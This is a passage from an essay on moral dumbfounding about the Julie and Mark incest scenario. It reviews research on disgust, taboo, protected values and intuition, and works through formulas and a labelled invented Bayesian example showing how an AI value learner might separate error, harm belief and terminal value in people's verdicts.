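| Eating or drinking something taboo | 6.29 | 5.28 |

Ignorance almost entirely excused the poisoner, but it excused the siblings much less. Expected harm doesn't readily explain this, since accidental poisoning hurts someone and still seemed much less wrong than accidental incest. A second experiment ruled out some other explanations, because people found the two accidents equally upsetting to read about and agreed that neither actor had known what he was doing. Participants showed the opposite pattern for failed attempts, judging an attempt to harm someone more severely than an attempt to commit incest.

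People seem to care a good deal about whether incest actually took place. This fits the terminal-value reading better than an account based only on character, because a man who tries and fails to commit incest shows the same character as one who succeeds.

The finding about accidents has been replicated. Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, preregistered their study and analysed responses from 383 of the 400 people they recruited. Innocent intentions again reduced condemnation of poisoning more than of incest, and the difference was slightly larger than in the original experiment. But they used only one story of each kind, about a cousin with a peanut allergy and a long-lost sibling. The incest story is also much stranger, so the two differ in more than harm and purity. Sweetman and Newman suggest that the strangeness could distract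 people from what the actor knew.

Kupfer and colleagues tried to remove such differences in a 2020 experiment. They paired everyday acts that affected other people in similar settings, such as farting in a full lift just before getting out and pressing the buttons for all the floors. They reported no significant difference in how much intent mattered (p = 0.079). Sweetman and McManus repeated the experiment with 234 people and found a small but significant difference. The original result also became significant when they reanalysed the data with a model suited to ratings on a scale.

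Most of the large gap between poisoning and incest may therefore come from features that incest doesn't share with milder impure acts. The replication used a story about incest, so a learner can still use the result to interpret verdicts about incest, but it shouldn't assume that people will be as unforgiving of other disgusting acts.

The rating of 4.24 for accidental incest is also hard to interpret. Participants had a single scale for how wrong the act was. Some may have used it to blame the siblings and others to say that something terrible had happened through nobody's fault, two judgments that people in Madagascar distinguish between.

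### Incest as a calamity in Madagascar

The anthropologists Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch lived for long periods among several peoples of Madagascar. Their paper *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (2015) describes how these peoples think about incest. People there call it *loza*, which means calamity or disaster. They believe that it causes crops to fail, canoes to overturn at sea, children to die, and babies to be born with horns, and that innocent relatives suffer too. The whole community has to help carry out expensive and dangerous rituals to put things right.

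These disasters follow whether or not the couple knew they were related. Astuti and Bloch told a few people a story about a brother and sister who are separated at birth, meet as adults, and have sex. The listeners said the two were not at fault, because they couldn't have known, but that terrible misfortune would still come upon their children and families.

The same people consider intentions carefully in other matters. If someone trips over a neighbour's bucket and breaks it, she apologises and replaces it. If she kicks it over on purpose, there will be a fight, and the village assembly may also make her pay compensation. Intentions also matter for many of the taboos people inherit from their ancestors, such as a ban on eating pork. Astuti asked 15 adults about a child abandoned at birth and raised by strangers, and 80% said that his father's food taboos would not affect him, because he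 doesn't know about them. People see nothing wrong with pork itself and avoid it out of respect for the ancestors who forbade it, so a child who has never heard of the ban can't show disrespect by breaking it.

People struggle to say why incest is different. When asked how it could cause so much destruction, they gave many answers that mostly restated the taboo and satisfied neither themselves nor the anthropologists. Astuti and Bloch suggest that the explanation lies in kinship, which in these villages gives people roles that outlast any individual. A father-in-law is owed respect even if he is poor, weak and mean, and his role will still exist after he dies. Incest makes such roles look like mere conventions that people could ignore, and if they were, people would have nothing left to guide how they treat one another. On their account, people talk about crops and canoes because they feel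 this threat but can't put it into words.

Astuti and Bloch expect that Malagasy villagers would go on condemning incest even if somebody answered each of their reasons in turn. But they never conducted such an interview, and their conclusions rest on years of living with people rather than on counts that others could check. The failed crops seem at first to support the harm-belief reading. If belief in harm were the only reason for the condemnation, a few good harvests after a known case of incest should calm people down. But a belief in disaster is difficult to test when people judge how serious an incestuous union was by the misfortunes that follow it.

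Even if they are right about kinship, the objection isn't obviously terminal. People may value the system of kinship for its own sake, or because they can't imagine living together without it. The second possibility is like the case of the driver at the red light, with society in place of the traffic. Either way, showing that one night was harmless doesn't answer the objection.

Astuti and Bloch suggest that Haidt's students in Virginia may have had a similar concern. The interviewer asked about two individuals in a cabin, but the students may have been wondering what sort of society would let brothers and sisters have sex. If so, they couldn't find reasons because they hadn't made the rule and didn't think it depended on their having a good argument for it. Astuti and Bloch acknowledge that this is a hypothesis, and nobody asked the students. Researchers could test it by asking participants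 to judge one secret act and, separately, a society in which such acts are normal. If people object far more strongly to the society and can say more about what is wrong with it, the interviewer asked the wrong question.

A learner could also go wrong by recording the prohibition too literally. In some parts of Madagascar, the children of two brothers may marry, while in others this counts as incest. People know about these differences and still agree that some unions between relatives must be forbidden. A system that learned a list of banned couples in one region would enforce the wrong list in a region with different rules, although people in both places want to protect the same thing.

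### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people treat kinship, the flag or human life as sacred, meaning they refuse to exchange it for anything else. When Royzman and colleagues gave the flag story to 26 students in Pennsylvania, only 27% called the woman's behaviour morally wrong. Those who did explained that the flag stood for freedom and the nation's history. Offering these students a reward for each flag cut into rags might only have offended them.

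Psychologists call such commitments protected values. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described them as values that people say they would not trade for any benefit. People who hold them often care little about quantity, and may think destroying one species is as bad as destroying many. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues showed that even considering a trade can cause offence. Their participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and keeping a million dollars for the hospital. They thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy.

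A value learner can't take "no benefit, however large" literally. If it gave the destruction of a species an infinite penalty, almost any building project would have an infinite expected penalty, because it has some tiny chance of destroying one. The learner would have to reject all such projects and couldn't rank them. With a large but finite penalty *W*, it could accept a project whose benefit exceeds *pW*, where *p* is the chance of the loss.

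People's behaviour suggests that the penalty is usually finite. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner reported that many people relaxed their absolute refusals when asked to think of counterexamples, and were more willing to accept a violation if the harm was small and unlikely. They concluded that people often state such values without having thought about the exceptions. A value that admits exceptions can still be terminal, though. For example, a parent who loves a child for the child's own sake may still accept the small risk of letting her cross the road.

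A learner has to distinguish this kind of bending from giving in to an interviewer. Ten students told Royzman and colleagues that incest breaks a moral rule. After the speech about harmlessness, seven of them said they had no strong reason for their view, although nothing in the speech contradicted their rule.

A counterexample addresses the rule directly. If someone says that siblings must never have sex under any circumstances, an interviewer could ask her about the children of Adam and Eve, who had nobody else to marry. If she allows that exception and still condemns Julie and Mark, the learner finds out something about what can override her rule, but has no reason to conclude that she never held it.

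## Whether unexplained condemnation is a mistake

People who still condemn Julie and Mark after giving up every reason can seem to be refusing to admit a mistake. Several psychologists and philosophers have argued from this impression that such condemnation deserves no weight. A designer who accepted their argument could delete unexplained condemnations from a learner's data, so it matters whether the premises are true.

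### The argument from a flash of feeling

The psychology comes from Haidt's social intuitionist model, which describes how two people influence each other's moral judgments. One person's intuition produces her judgment, and she finds reasons afterwards if someone wants them. Her reasons, or simply her disapproval, may then change the other person's intuitions. Haidt also allowed for people who reason their way to a judgment alone, or who change their minds in private reflection, but he thought both were less common. If the model is right, the reasons someone gives for condemning the siblings didn't produce her verdict, so it's no surprise that the verdict survives when an interviewer refutes those reasons.

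In 1991, Turiel and two colleagues reported that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and concluded that factual beliefs shape moral judgments. Haidt used his model to argue that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief about conception. He offered the model only as a plausible alternative, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgment.

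The philosophers Joshua Greene and Peter Singer have questioned whether some moral intuitions should be trusted. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), Greene argued that when people judge an act wrong whatever its consequences, the judgment often begins as an emotional reaction, and that philosophers then invent principles to justify it. He compared these philosophers to a woman who gives a different reason for liking each man she dates, although a friend can predict her opinion from the man's height. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer argued that we shouldn't trust a moral intuition merely because evolution left us with it. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by explaining where the belief came from.

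Condemnation of sibling incest seems a good candidate for a mistake. Children of siblings are much more likely to have serious genetic disorders, so natural selection would have favoured people who found the idea repellent. Julie and Mark's contraception removes that danger but leaves the repulsion in place. The strength of people's condemnation also seems to depend on their own childhood, which has no obvious bearing on whether Julie did wrong. In 2003, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides found that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex while growing up condemned incest between others more strongly.

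Applied to Julie and Mark, the argument runs as follows:

1. A feeling or a trained habit produces the condemnation, and people find their reasons afterwards.
2. The feeling or habit responds to the fact that the two are siblings, whether or not anyone could get hurt.
3. Being siblings doesn't matter morally if nobody could get hurt.
4. The condemnation is therefore no evidence that they did wrong.

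Psychologists can test the first two steps, but no experiment can establish the third. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), Selim Berker made this objection to Greene's work on other dilemmas, arguing that its conclusions depend on an assumption about which features of an act matter, and that brain research doesn't supply that assumption. Someone who reads her own verdict as a terminal value thinks kinship matters even when nobody gets hurt. A psychologist who tells her that her feeling responds to kinship and ignores harm has described her view without giving her any reason to drop it.

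Singer and Greene are also looking for a different kind of mistake from the one a value learner has to detect. They ask whether a verdict is a good guide to what is right, whereas on the error reading, the verdict reflects nothing the person values. Evolution presumably also explains why parents love their children, but parents who learn this don't conclude that they never valued them. A debunking explanation would support the error reading only if people disowned their verdict on hearing it. Some people might well disown their condemnation of Julie and Mark on learning that it began as protection against inbreeding, but others would be glad that evolution had given them the right attitude.

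### Whether disgust produces the verdict

The first step is easiest to test with a feeling unrelated to the act. Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants judged moral offences more harshly when the story contained their word. Another story was about Dan, a student representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. Some participants who felt disgust while reading it thought Dan had done something wrong, and one explained that he seemed to be up to something. This is what an error would look like, because the experimenters knew that the hypnosis had caused the feeling and that Dan had done nothing wrong. But on average, even the disgusted participants rated his behaviour close to the "not at all wrong" end of the scale.

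Other researchers used a foul-smelling spray, sat people at a filthy desk, or showed them a film scene of a man digging through a blocked toilet. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 such experiments, many of them unpublished. It expressed each result as a fraction of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary between people.

| Experiments | Increase in condemnation | 95% confidence interval |
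|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| 31 published | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| 19 unpublished | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.16 |
| Published, corrected for missing studies | −0.01 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The published experiments found a small effect and the unpublished ones found almost none, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish successes. The correction in the last row estimates what the published results would look like if the missing experiments had been published too. Landy and Goodwin treat the figure of 0.11 as an upper limit because a participant at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for putting her there, and annoyance alone could make her judge more harshly.

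If ratings on a scale from −5 to +5 have a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.11 standard deviations would lower them by about 0.2 points, far too little to turn indifference into condemnation. Disgust from unrelated sources also did not affect judgments of impure acts, such as unusual sex, more than judgments of other offences, although many researchers had expected it to.

Bad tastes and smells seemed to be an exception, since they had larger effects than pictures or memories. In the most striking experiment, 57 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, water or fruit punch and then judged six stories. Those who drank the tonic were harsher than the others by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). The stories included a man who eats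 his dead dog and another who has a sexual relationship with his second cousin. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch. Participants found the tonic thoroughly disgusting, so a weak drink can't explain why the ratings were so similar.

Two further experiments, with 87 and 510 people, tested whether disgust from an unrelated source makes people condemn neutral acts such as Dan's. Landy and Goodwin had found slight evidence that it might, based on 13 studies. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports that the two experiments favoured the conclusion that disgust has no effect on moral ratings of either neutral or wrong acts. A Japanese replication with 498 people, *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust* (Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka, 2023), also found no effect, but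 it adds little because participants who wrote about something that had sickened them were no more disgusted afterwards than those who wrote about an ordinary day.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, put the average correlation at 0.23, using data from 72,443 people. But *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* reports four studies in which sensitivity to many other feelings also predicted moral judgments, and sensitivity to disgust also predicted nonmoral ones. This may be because some people react strongly to most things.

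Given these results, a designer can't correct a learner's data by assuming that raters were in a disgusted mood and subtracting the effect, because such moods have hardly any effect. However, the experiments provide much less evidence about disgust at the act itself. People may ignore a bad taste in the mouth because they know it didn't come from the act they are judging, whereas a reader disgusted by the thought of Julie and Mark having sex knows that the act is what disgusts her. Landy and Goodwin accept that disgust at the act could still be the main cause of condemnation.

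One experiment they describe comes closer to testing this. Participants read about someone who could prevent a serious harm only by committing incest, which set disgust at the incest against sympathy for the potential victims. Participants' beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their judgments better than the relative strength of the two feelings did. Similarly, expected harm predicted condemnation of Julie and Mark better than nausea did, though in other studies disgust was the better predictor.

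Even if disgust at the act causes the verdict, the verdict could still express a value, since people discover that they value fairness by getting angry when somebody cheats them. A critic would have to show that disgust is a source of error by showing that it responds to things the person herself thinks irrelevant, as it did in the story about Dan.

### A habit nobody has had to defend

The condemnation might instead be a habit. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* proposes that people learn to sort acts into right and wrong much as they learn to sort anything else. A frequent traveller knows at a glance what to pack because she has packed so often, though she may never have worked out a rule. Similarly, each time a child sees adults treat an act as wrong, or treats it as wrong herself, the classification becomes a little quicker and more automatic.

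According to this theory, general principles develop late. A child who has learned that hitting is wrong and that kicking is wrong may group them as hurting people, and later add hurting animals. The result looks like a rule, and she may cite it as one, but she still classifies new cases by their similarity to old ones and by whatever the situation brings to mind.

This would explain dumbfounding, because people seldom discuss taboos and so rarely practise defending their verdicts on them. The paper mentions a committee of the Scottish Parliament that dismissed a petition to legalise incest without discussion. People can be dumbfounded outside morality too, for example when they struggle to explain why they would call an imaginary creature a cat.

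If the theory is right, people's ability to give reasons for a verdict mostly reflects practice. A person who has argued about abortion for years will have an answer to every objection, but she may have reached her verdict the same way she reached her verdict on incest. A learner that trusted explained verdicts and discarded unexplained ones would favour verdicts on the topics people like to debate.

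A habit can still be mistaken. Children have learned by the same process to condemn using the left hand or marrying someone of another race. How well someone has learned a classification is no evidence of whether her teachers had good grounds for it. They may have had better grounds than she does, or they may have learned it the same way.

The theory also makes it harder for a learner to extend people's verdicts to new cases. If people aren't applying a rule when they condemn Julie and Mark, the learner has no rule to recover, and people's answers about step-siblings or siblings raised apart will depend on which familiar case each one resembles. The learner could still predict those answers, but it shouldn't describe them as applications of a principle that people hold.

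### Judging and explaining under load

If people reach a verdict quickly but need effort to find reasons, distracting them should make reasons harder to find without changing the verdict. In a second study that Björklund and colleagues left out of their original report, half the participants did a task that took up part of their attention. More of the distracted participants were dumbfounded, but they reached the same verdicts as the others and were no easier to persuade.

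In *Manipulating Moral Dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues tried this four times with the computerised story of Julie and Mark. In the first study, one group had to memorise eight letters and numbers before reading the story and reproduce them after the critical slide. In the other three studies, the group had to remember patterns of dots instead. The table shows how many people chose each answer on the critical slide.

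| Study | Memory task | "I can provide a valid reason" | "I can't think of a reason" | "There is nothing wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 21 of 33 | 7 | 5 |
| | Eight characters | 12 of 33 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | Easy patterns | 25 of 49 | 11 | 13 |
| | Harder patterns | 24 of 51 | 16 | 11 |
| 3 | None | 41 of 61 | 5 | 15 |
| | Dot patterns | 36 of 68 | 17 | 15 |
| 4 | None | 41 of 63 | 10 | 12 |
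| | Dot patterns | 35 of 64 | 10 | 19 |

The memory task didn't change people's first rating of what the siblings had done in any of the four studies. It may have made them less likely to claim a reason, but their answers differed significantly only in the first and third studies. In the first, ten more people decided that there was nothing wrong, while in the third, twelve more admitted to having no reason. The researchers had predicted that either answer might become more common, so they would have counted both results as successes.

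Across all four studies, McHugh and colleagues report that 48% of people with a memory task claimed a reason, compared with 65% of people without one. This comparison overstates the evidence. Everyone in the second study had a task, but when the researchers combined the figures, they counted people who did it badly as having had none, and those people differ from the rest in more than their memory load. If everyone stays in their assigned group, the figures are 50% and 62%. In the third and fourth studies, the researchers also dropped participants who did badly at the memory task, which was possible only in the groups that had one. McHugh and colleagues call their findings inconclusive.

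A later, much larger experiment was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to an analysis before collecting data. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports that among 1,686 participants, a memory task made people less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, without changing their judgments. For the Julie and Mark scenario alone, the evidence was inconclusive.

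Explaining a verdict therefore seems to require attention that reaching the verdict does not. This supports Haidt's claim that people don't reason their way to the verdict on the spot, but it doesn't show that the verdict has no basis. Similarly, someone trying to remember eight characters can still recognise her sister's voice on the phone, even though she would find it harder than usual to describe the voice.

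The result also applies to data collection. Raters who are paid by the item and judge hundreds of items a day are under a constant mental load, much like participants given a memory task. Many of their verdicts will be unexplained because they had no time to explain them, so a designer shouldn't treat a missing explanation from these raters as a sign of a mistake.

### Knowing a rule without being able to state it

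Failing to explain a verdict is evidence of error only if people find mistaken verdicts harder to explain than sound ones. The philosopher Susan Dwyer, in *Moral Dumbfounding and the Linguistic Analogy* (2009), doubted this and compared moral judgment to grammar. English speakers say "a big red bus" and hear that "a red big bus" is wrong, but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives, and nobody concludes from this that they are wrong about English. Dwyer suggested that people judge acts using principles they can't inspect, in which case they would often be dumbfounded.

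Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser found such a principle in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006). They gave people pairs of stories that differed in one respect and asked them to explain any difference in their verdicts. People thought it worse to harm someone by acting than by failing to act, and most could give that as their reason. They also thought it worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect, but only about a third could explain that difference.

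The study also shows that a principle isn't necessarily sound just because people can state it. People judged harm more severely when it involved touching the victim, and many of them noticed this when asked to explain their judgments. But some then denied that touching should make any difference. Because these people identified the cause of their extra severity and rejected it, a learner could reasonably treat that severity as a bias. It would have better grounds for doing so than when people can't explain their judgments at all.

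Consistency doesn't prove that a judgment is sound either, since optical illusions fool people consistently. The comparison with grammar is weak here, because it's hard to see how a sentence could be ungrammatical if all native speakers accept it after careful thought, but whole societies have accepted slavery. This weakness matters less to a value learner than to a moral philosopher, because the learner is trying to find out what people value, and people have more authority over that than over what is right.

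Speakers sometimes misjudge sentences by their own standards. "More people have been to Paris than I have" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. Linguists count the initial approval as a mistake because speakers withdraw it when they look closely, whether or not they can state the rule that the sentence breaks. By the same test, condemning Julie and Mark is a mistake if people withdraw their condemnation when they think about the case carefully.

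### Intuition as learned caution

The philosopher Peter Railton's *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014) offers an account of what the condemnation might be tracking. It describes feelings as part of a learning system that keeps estimating the value and risk of what is going on around us. We never put much of what this system learns into words. In the Iowa gambling task, for example, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run, and many start to avoid the bad decks before they can say what is wrong with them.

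Railton changed the story of Julie and Mark so that a brother and sister play Russian roulette instead of having sex. Nobody gets hurt, they enjoy it, they decide not to do it again, and it brings them closer. Readers still think it was wrong, just as they think a drunk driver who gets home safely did something wrong. If they sense that sex between siblings also risks something precious, they are responding to a real feature of the original story.

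Anyone can give the reason against Russian roulette, however, while many people can't give one against what Julie and Mark did. Railton would reply that experience teaches people more about families than they can put into words. This is plausible, but he offered it as an interpretation and didn't measure what dumbfounded people sense. The gambling task itself gives some reason for caution, because when Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players in more detail, they found that players usually knew more about the decks than earlier, vaguer questions had brought out. Much of what looks like wordless intuition may be knowledge that nobody has asked about properly, as the credulity checks also suggested.

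People can also follow a rule that protects them without anyone knowing how it works. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid moray eels, barracuda, sharks and some other sea creatures. These are the species most likely to carry ciguatera, a toxin that builds up in reef fish. Joseph and Natalie Henrich (2010) calculated in *The evolution of cultural adaptations* that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30% during pregnancy and 60% during breastfeeding. The women they asked didn't mention toxins, but some said that eating these species might cause a baby to be born with rough skin or smelly joints.

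An interviewer could easily dumbfound these women by introducing them to smooth-skinned children whose mothers had eaten shark, because the women would have no other reason to offer. A learner that adopted the error reading would then drop the taboo, and more women would be poisoned. A learner that adopted the harm-belief reading would do the same if it checked only the harm that the women named. The useful information is in the rule itself, which can work even if nobody who follows it has a true belief about why.

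The Henrichs also found taboos that protected nobody. They argued that people extend a useful taboo to similar but harmless foods, and copy respected women without knowing which of their habits matter. A woman on Yasawa can't tell from the strength of her conviction whether the taboo she is following protects anyone.

### When learned caution is reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein named two conditions for trusting an experienced person's hunch. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the person must have had the chance to learn its regularities, with reasonably quick and clear feedback. Firefighters can learn to sense that a floor is about to collapse, but investors don't learn to sense which shares will do best next year. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene likewise thought that people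 should rely less on automatic reactions when a problem is unfamiliar. So he and Railton could agree about when an intuition deserves trust, and disagree mainly about whether the intuition against Julie and Mark does.

The fish taboos meet these conditions fairly well for the community as a whole. People on the island eat fish constantly, symptoms of poisoning usually appear within a day, and the same species cause it repeatedly. No single woman has to work out the pattern if women notice who falls ill and copy those who stay well.

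Incest between adult siblings is different because hardly anyone has tried it, and those who have don't talk about it. The cases that become public mostly involve abuse or ended badly, so people see skewed evidence. Suppose that out of 100 pairs of consenting adult siblings, 20 come to regret it and 80 don't. If half of the unhappy cases become known, but only 5% of the others, the public will hear of 10 that went wrong and four that didn't. People would conclude that such relationships end badly 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. These numbers are invented, but people will overestimate the risk as long as bad outcomes are more likely to become known than good ones.

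People do have plenty of experience with related matters, such as how sex changes a friendship, how hard it is to go back afterwards, and how long a family remembers a quarrel. Someone who grew up with a brother also knows what there is to lose, which suggests a more charitable explanation of why people who lived longer with a sibling condemn incest more strongly. So some experience supports the sense that Julie and Mark were risking their relationship. The sense that they were doing something biologically dangerous is less relevant to their case, because it fits a world without contraception.

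Condemnation is harder to justify as a response to risk in the other harmless taboo scenarios. Almost nobody has experience of eating human flesh, so readers' alarm at Jennifer's cannibalism can't come from having seen it cause harm. Their alarm may still reflect inherited caution about corpses and disease, but the story rules out any risk of infection. The woman who cleans her bathroom with a flag is in no danger. People may have learned to expect trouble from such acts by seeing how others react to them, but that lesson doesn't apply when she is alone.

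None of this experience involves acts guaranteed to be safe. Nobody in real life knows before having sex with a sibling that both of them will enjoy it and never regret it. An act stipulated to be safe is therefore outside any experience that could have shaped the intuition, even when it resembles familiar acts in every other way. A pilot who flinches when a flight simulator shows the ground rushing up is reacting as she was trained to, but her flinch isn't evidence that the simulator is dangerous.

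A reader who doesn't believe the guarantee is responding to the sort of night that real siblings might have, and her caution may be well founded. But a reader who believes the guarantee, and accepts that the siblings had it in advance, can't be detecting a risk, because she agrees that there was none. Her condemnation could be caution that has outlasted its purpose, which is the error reading, or an objection to incest that never depended on risk. Neither Railton's defence of intuition nor the debunking argument shows which it is, because both are about whether the feeling is a good guide to something else. She might be able to tell if someone asked her whether she would be glad to lose the feeling.

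## How a learner could work out the cause of a condemnation

A person's condemnation of an act may come partly from bias, partly from harm she expects, and partly from an objection to the act itself. A value learner can therefore compare the error, harm-belief and terminal-value readings by treating them as parts of one sum. It sees only the total in her verdict, so it has to work out how much each part contributes.

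### One formula for three readings

Let *S* be the strength of her condemnation:

*S* = (*h* × *p*) + *t* + *b*

- *p* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that somebody gets hurt, as she sees it.
- *h* is the weight she puts on harm, meaning how much *S* would rise if she went from being sure that nobody gets hurt to being sure that somebody does.
- *t* is the weight she puts on the taboo itself, whatever the consequences.
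- *b* is bias, which covers anything that shifts her verdict without reflecting what she values.

People also make random slips, so the learner needs a rule that turns *S* into a probability. The usual choice is the logistic rule, in which *e* is about 2.72:

probability of condemning = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*S*))

A strength of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a strength of 2 gives 88%, and a strength of −2 gives 12%. Developers use the same curve for reward models.

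Suppose 88% of a group of like-minded people condemn Julie and Mark, so *S* is 2 for each person in the group. The table shows three ways to reach that total and, for each, the share who would condemn the siblings if someone convinced the group that nobody could get hurt (*p* = 0) or removed the bias (*b* = 0).

| Reading | (*h* × *p*) + *t* + *b* | Condemn now | After harm is disproved | After bias is removed |
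|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm belief | (4 × 0.5) + 0 + 0 | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| Terminal value | 0 + 2 + 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Error | 0 + 0 + 2 | 88% | 88% | 50% |

All three explanations fit the verdicts equally well. More verdicts on the same story wouldn't distinguish them, because they differ only in their predictions about what would happen if something changed.

At a strength of 0, half the group would still condemn the siblings, because 0 means nothing inclines them either way. A designer who thinks people approve of most things by default could subtract a fixed threshold from *S*, but the threshold would be another unknown in the same total.

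A learner may also be unable to tell from verdicts alone how strong an objection is, because people with a strong objection who answer carelessly can give the same verdicts as people with a mild objection who answer carefully. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) describes a similar problem in experiments where people judged which of two cages an experimenter had drawn balls from. Their choices depended on the size of the reward divided by the amount of noise, so researchers could estimate only that ratio from the choices, not the reward or the noise separately.

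If a designer leaves *p* out because the story stipulates that nobody got hurt, the other terms have to account for the whole total, and a group whose real numbers are (4 × 0.5) + 0 + 0 will look like one with *t* = 2. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits. A driver who avoids a bridge because he wrongly thinks it is closed will seem to dislike bridges.

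If the learner does know *p*, it can estimate the weight on harm by comparing stories. Suppose the group puts the chance of harm at 0.5 in the original story and at 0.1 in a version where the siblings live contentedly into old age. If the share who condemn them falls from 88% to 77%, *S* falls from 2 to 1.2. A drop of 0.4 in *p* therefore lowers *S* by 0.8, so *h* is 2. Harm contributed 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the original total, and *t* and *b* together contributed the other 1.

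More stories of this kind can't show how that remaining 1 divides between the taboo and the bias, because *t* and *b* always appear together in them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) calls this sort of remainder the "ambiguity", meaning whatever people's feedback leaves open about their values even when the learner has a correct model of their beliefs. The ambiguity doesn't depend on what the values are, so a designer can work out what the verdicts will leave unsettled before collecting any.

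### An invented example

Besides giving a verdict, a participant in a dumbfounding study says whether she has a reason and whether she believes the story. A learner can combine these answers using Bayes's rule. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reading, multiplies it by the likelihood of each answer (the probability of that answer if the reading is true), and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

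The likelihoods below are invented, because no study has measured them.

| Answer | Error | Harm belief | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still condemns the act after the counterarguments | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Admits having no reason | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Disbelieves the stipulation of harmlessness | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The first row is based on the assumption that people give up a mistaken verdict more easily than one that expresses a value. In the second row, even someone who expects harm has a 40% chance of admitting that she has no reason, since she may think the interviewer has told her to leave harm out. In the third row, people with a terminal objection are equally likely to believe or doubt the story, because their objection doesn't depend on it.

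Suppose a woman gives all three answers and the learner starts with equal priors. It multiplies down each column:

- error: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09
- harm belief: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.266
- terminal value: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18

These add up to 0.536. Dividing each by that total gives 0.17 for error, 0.50 for harm belief and 0.34 for terminal value. (Rounding makes them add up to slightly more than 1.)

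If she believes the stipulation instead, the last row changes to 0.7, 0.05 and 0.5. Harm belief is then almost impossible, and error and terminal value are about equally likely.

This calculation assumes that doubting the story is evidence that a person condemned the act because of harm. But a verdict may create a belief in harm, and psychologists haven't settled how often that happens. If it always happens, people who condemn the act will doubt the story whatever their original grounds were, so the likelihood of disbelief is 0.95 in every column. That likelihood then cancels out, and the credulity check doesn't help the learner work out why people condemned the act.

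| What the learner knows | Error | Harm belief | Terminal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| She still condemns the act and has no reason | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| She also disbelieves the stipulation | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| She believes the stipulation instead | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| She disbelieves it, but verdicts create harm beliefs | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| She disbelieves it, and there is an even chance that verdicts create harm beliefs | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

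In the first row, the learner's probabilities are still close to its priors of one third each, because her persistence is evidence against error and her lack of a reason is about equally strong evidence for it. With these numbers, moral dumbfounding alone is almost no evidence about its cause.

The last row is probably closest to the situation of a learner that has read the psychology. Disbelief in the stipulation still favours the harm-belief reading over error, but no longer over terminal value. Belief in the stipulation is more robust evidence. Assuming the same even chance that verdicts create harm beliefs, the harm-belief reading has a probability of only 0.06 if a woman accepts the story.

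The result also depends on the priors. If the learner had started with 0.6 for error and 0.2 for each of the other readings, it would have assigned the woman who disbelieves the stipulation 0.38 for error, 0.37 for harm belief and 0.25 for terminal value. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the answers are independent within each reading. A woman who wants to please the interviewer may both give up her reasons and say she believes the story, and the learner would then count her politeness twice.

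A designer could not replace the invented numbers just by surveying thousands of people. Three yes-or-no answers can combine in at most eight ways, so a survey of any size gives at most seven independent proportions. The model has eleven unknowns: nine likelihoods and two proportions for how common the readings are (the third follows from the other two). Many different sets of numbers would therefore fit the survey perfectly. The designer could measure the likelihoods directly if he already knew why some of the people had condemned the act, but that is what he is trying to find out.

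### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same difficulty applies to any attempt to infer what people value from what they do, unless the learner assumes something about how rational they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function contains everything she values. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and contains all her skill, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy, which is what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already has the entire policy, so watching her for longer can't help.

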